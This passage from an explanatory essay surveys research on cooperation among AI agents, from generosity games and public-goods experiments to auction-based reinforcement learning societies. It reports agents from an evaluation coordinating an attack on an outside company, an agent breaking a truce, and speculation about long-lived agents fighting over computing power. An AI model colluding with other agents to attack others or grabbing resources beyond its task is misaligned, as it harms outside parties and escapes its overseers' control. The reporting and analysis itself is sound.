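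Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) studied generosity in "Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents". An agent could give away part of what it had, and the recipient got twice that amount. The recipient couldn't repay the gift directly, but agents could see how a recipient had treated others. After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents learned from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and richer over ten generations, while groups of GPT-4o hardly cooperated. Claude did even better when agents could spend resources to punish each other, but the other models didn't.

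These models are now old. Later ones are much better at working out consequences, which should help with the lake but may hurt where a model can gain by being selfish. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado (2025) had models choose whether to keep their points or put them into a pool that was doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did so 20 per cent of the time. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that o1 models also cooperated poorly in a longer game where players could punish those who didn't contribute, while some models without this kind of reasoning kept cooperating.

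Better reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation, however, since Google's newer models cooperated more than its older ones in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas.

Levine and Muthukrishna plan to test agents in larger and more lifelike simulations. They report that four leading models changed a moral judgement in up to 22 per cent of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. An agent like that might honour an agreement at first and later find a reason to break it, even if what it stood to gain had not changed.

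### A market with designers

A carefully designed market of selfish learning agents can work very well. Researchers usually train one program to choose every action in a task. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) replaced that program with a small society of agents, each able to take only one action, such as stepping left or stepping right. At every moment the agents bid for the right to act. The winner acted, then received any reward from the task and, in effect, a payment from the winner of the next auction.

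Suppose the task is to walk to the right end of a corridor, where the last step earns a reward of 0.8. The agent that takes that step should be willing to pay nearly 0.8 to take it, which gives the agent that acts just before it a reason to bring the society to that spot, and so on back to the start. No agent has to understand the whole route, just as Hayek's users of tin don't need to know why the price rose.

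This worked only under the right auction rule. Chang and colleagues used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so the agent has no reason to lie about what winning is worth to it.

The auction could still choose the wrong agent. Suppose the right to act is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids nothing. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to replace it, so neither has a reason to change its bid. The auction could also create money, because each winner paid only the second-highest bid but the previous winner received the full winning bid. In the corridor, agents could bid each other up in a bubble until the society went left, away from the reward.

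Chang and colleagues solved this by giving every agent a duplicate with the same ability. They proved that a stable outcome is possible in which the two duplicates bid the same amount, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal and the amounts paid and received match. Here copies made the market more competitive, because each copy kept its own earnings. Societies with duplicates learned to reach the end of the corridor. In a harder task, agents had to turn and shift distorted pictures of digits until another program could read them, and the societies succeeded about 93 per cent of the time. In a third task, a society adapted faster than a single program when the goal changed.

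Chang and colleagues compare ordinary training to a command economy and their own method to a market economy. But they chose the auction rule, decided how many copies of each agent to make, and made every agent's income ultimately depend on the reward for the task they wanted done. No agent could act without winning an auction, and none could take another's money. Their work is a good argument for leaving decisions to the agents, but not an argument against having an authority that sets the rules.

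Agents have also coordinated on a large scale when nobody wanted them to. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents cooperated without a market, and cooperating with one another did not keep them from attacking a company outside the group.

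### Lasting goals, property and long histories

The agents in the trading experiments had only the goals given in their instructions, and only for as long as the run lasted. A vending agent pursues money because it was prompted to, and it has nothing to spend the money on afterwards. Sutton's argument concerns agents that keep one overarching goal for years and form their own smaller goals in pursuit of it. Such an agent might want computing power for a project of its own, and would then have a reason to protect that computing power and perhaps to fight over it.

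Hardly any of the agents owned anything either. Claude came closest in Anthropic's market, where one employee told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5. It chose 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in the office on Claude's behalf. All other gains went to people or disappeared when the simulation ended. No trial has let an agent build up profits from year to year and use them to hire lawyers or buy out a rival.

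The experiments also ran for a limited time. A vending agent knows when its year will end, so under the theory of repeated dealing it has little reason to keep a truce near the end. In Diagon, trading patterns settled within the 24 rounds, but Liu and colleagues say that trust might have kept changing after that. Nobody has tested agents that have dealt with one another for decades.

Most of these markets also made theft impossible. Opus 5 could break a truce with Kimi K3, but it couldn't empty Kimi K3's machine. The results therefore can't show whether a much stronger agent would keep trading if it could take what it wanted.

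Longer histories could change the results in either direction. Employers in Diagon might pay more reliably if they expected to need the same workers for 50 years. Vending agents that expected to compete with each other for that long might also stop undercutting each other, which would let the price floor of $2.15 hold.
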